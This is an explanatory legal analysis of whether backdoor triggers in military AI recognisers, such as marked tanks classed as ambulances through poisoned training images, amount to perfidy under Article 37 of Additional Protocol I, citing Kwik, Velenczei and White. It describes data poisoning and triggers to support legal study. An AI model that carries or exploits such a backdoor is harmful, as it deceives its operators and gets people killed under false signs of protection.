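Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary to believe that the law entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that confidence. For example, it is perfidy to pretend to surrender in order to attack. A trigger that makes a recogniser report a tank as a truck is probably a ruse, because a military truck, unlike an ambulance, has no special protection.

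If a recogniser reports a vehicle marked with a trigger as an ambulance, a weapon holds its fire, and soldiers in the vehicle then kill the weapon's crew, this may not count as perfidy because only software was deceived. Kwik (2024) preferred the view that the "adversary" in Article 37, which bans perfidy, must be a human, since machines only execute their programming. He thought perfidy would be easier to argue if a human operator cancelled the strike because of the false label. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, also doubted that an AI system could form the belief that perfidy requires.

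In June 2026, Kwik and Velenczei joined White in arguing for a broader reading of perfidy in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published in Articles of War. The test would be whether a false signal made the system hold back as the law requires, and whether the attacker exploited this to harm people. They reason that the rule exists to keep signs of protection trustworthy. If the law allowed attackers to deceive machines, the forces that programmed their weapons most carefully to spare ambulances would be the easiest to exploit, and would have a reason to stop taking that care. Their examples include a broadcast that sounds like random noise to people but that a recogniser classes as a medical convoy, which is very close to a transmitted trigger.

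This is an argument by scholars, not a court ruling, but it fits the purpose of the rule better than the narrow reading does. Even on this reading, Article 37 does not prohibit the deception if the marked vehicle only slips past and nobody is killed, injured or captured. The United States and Israel are also not parties to the Protocol, though the 1907 Hague Regulations already prohibited killing or wounding "treacherously" (Price, 2020). Painting a real red cross on the tank would break separate rules on protective emblems, whatever the recogniser's output.

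A backdoor could make intent easier to prove than an evasion patch would. Someone who makes a patch may see only that the weapon holds its fire and, as Kwik notes in Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), may not know which label caused it. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to choose the label beforehand. Training images of marked tanks labelled "ambulance" would be good evidence of the attacker's intent, but investigators would still have to show who supplied them.
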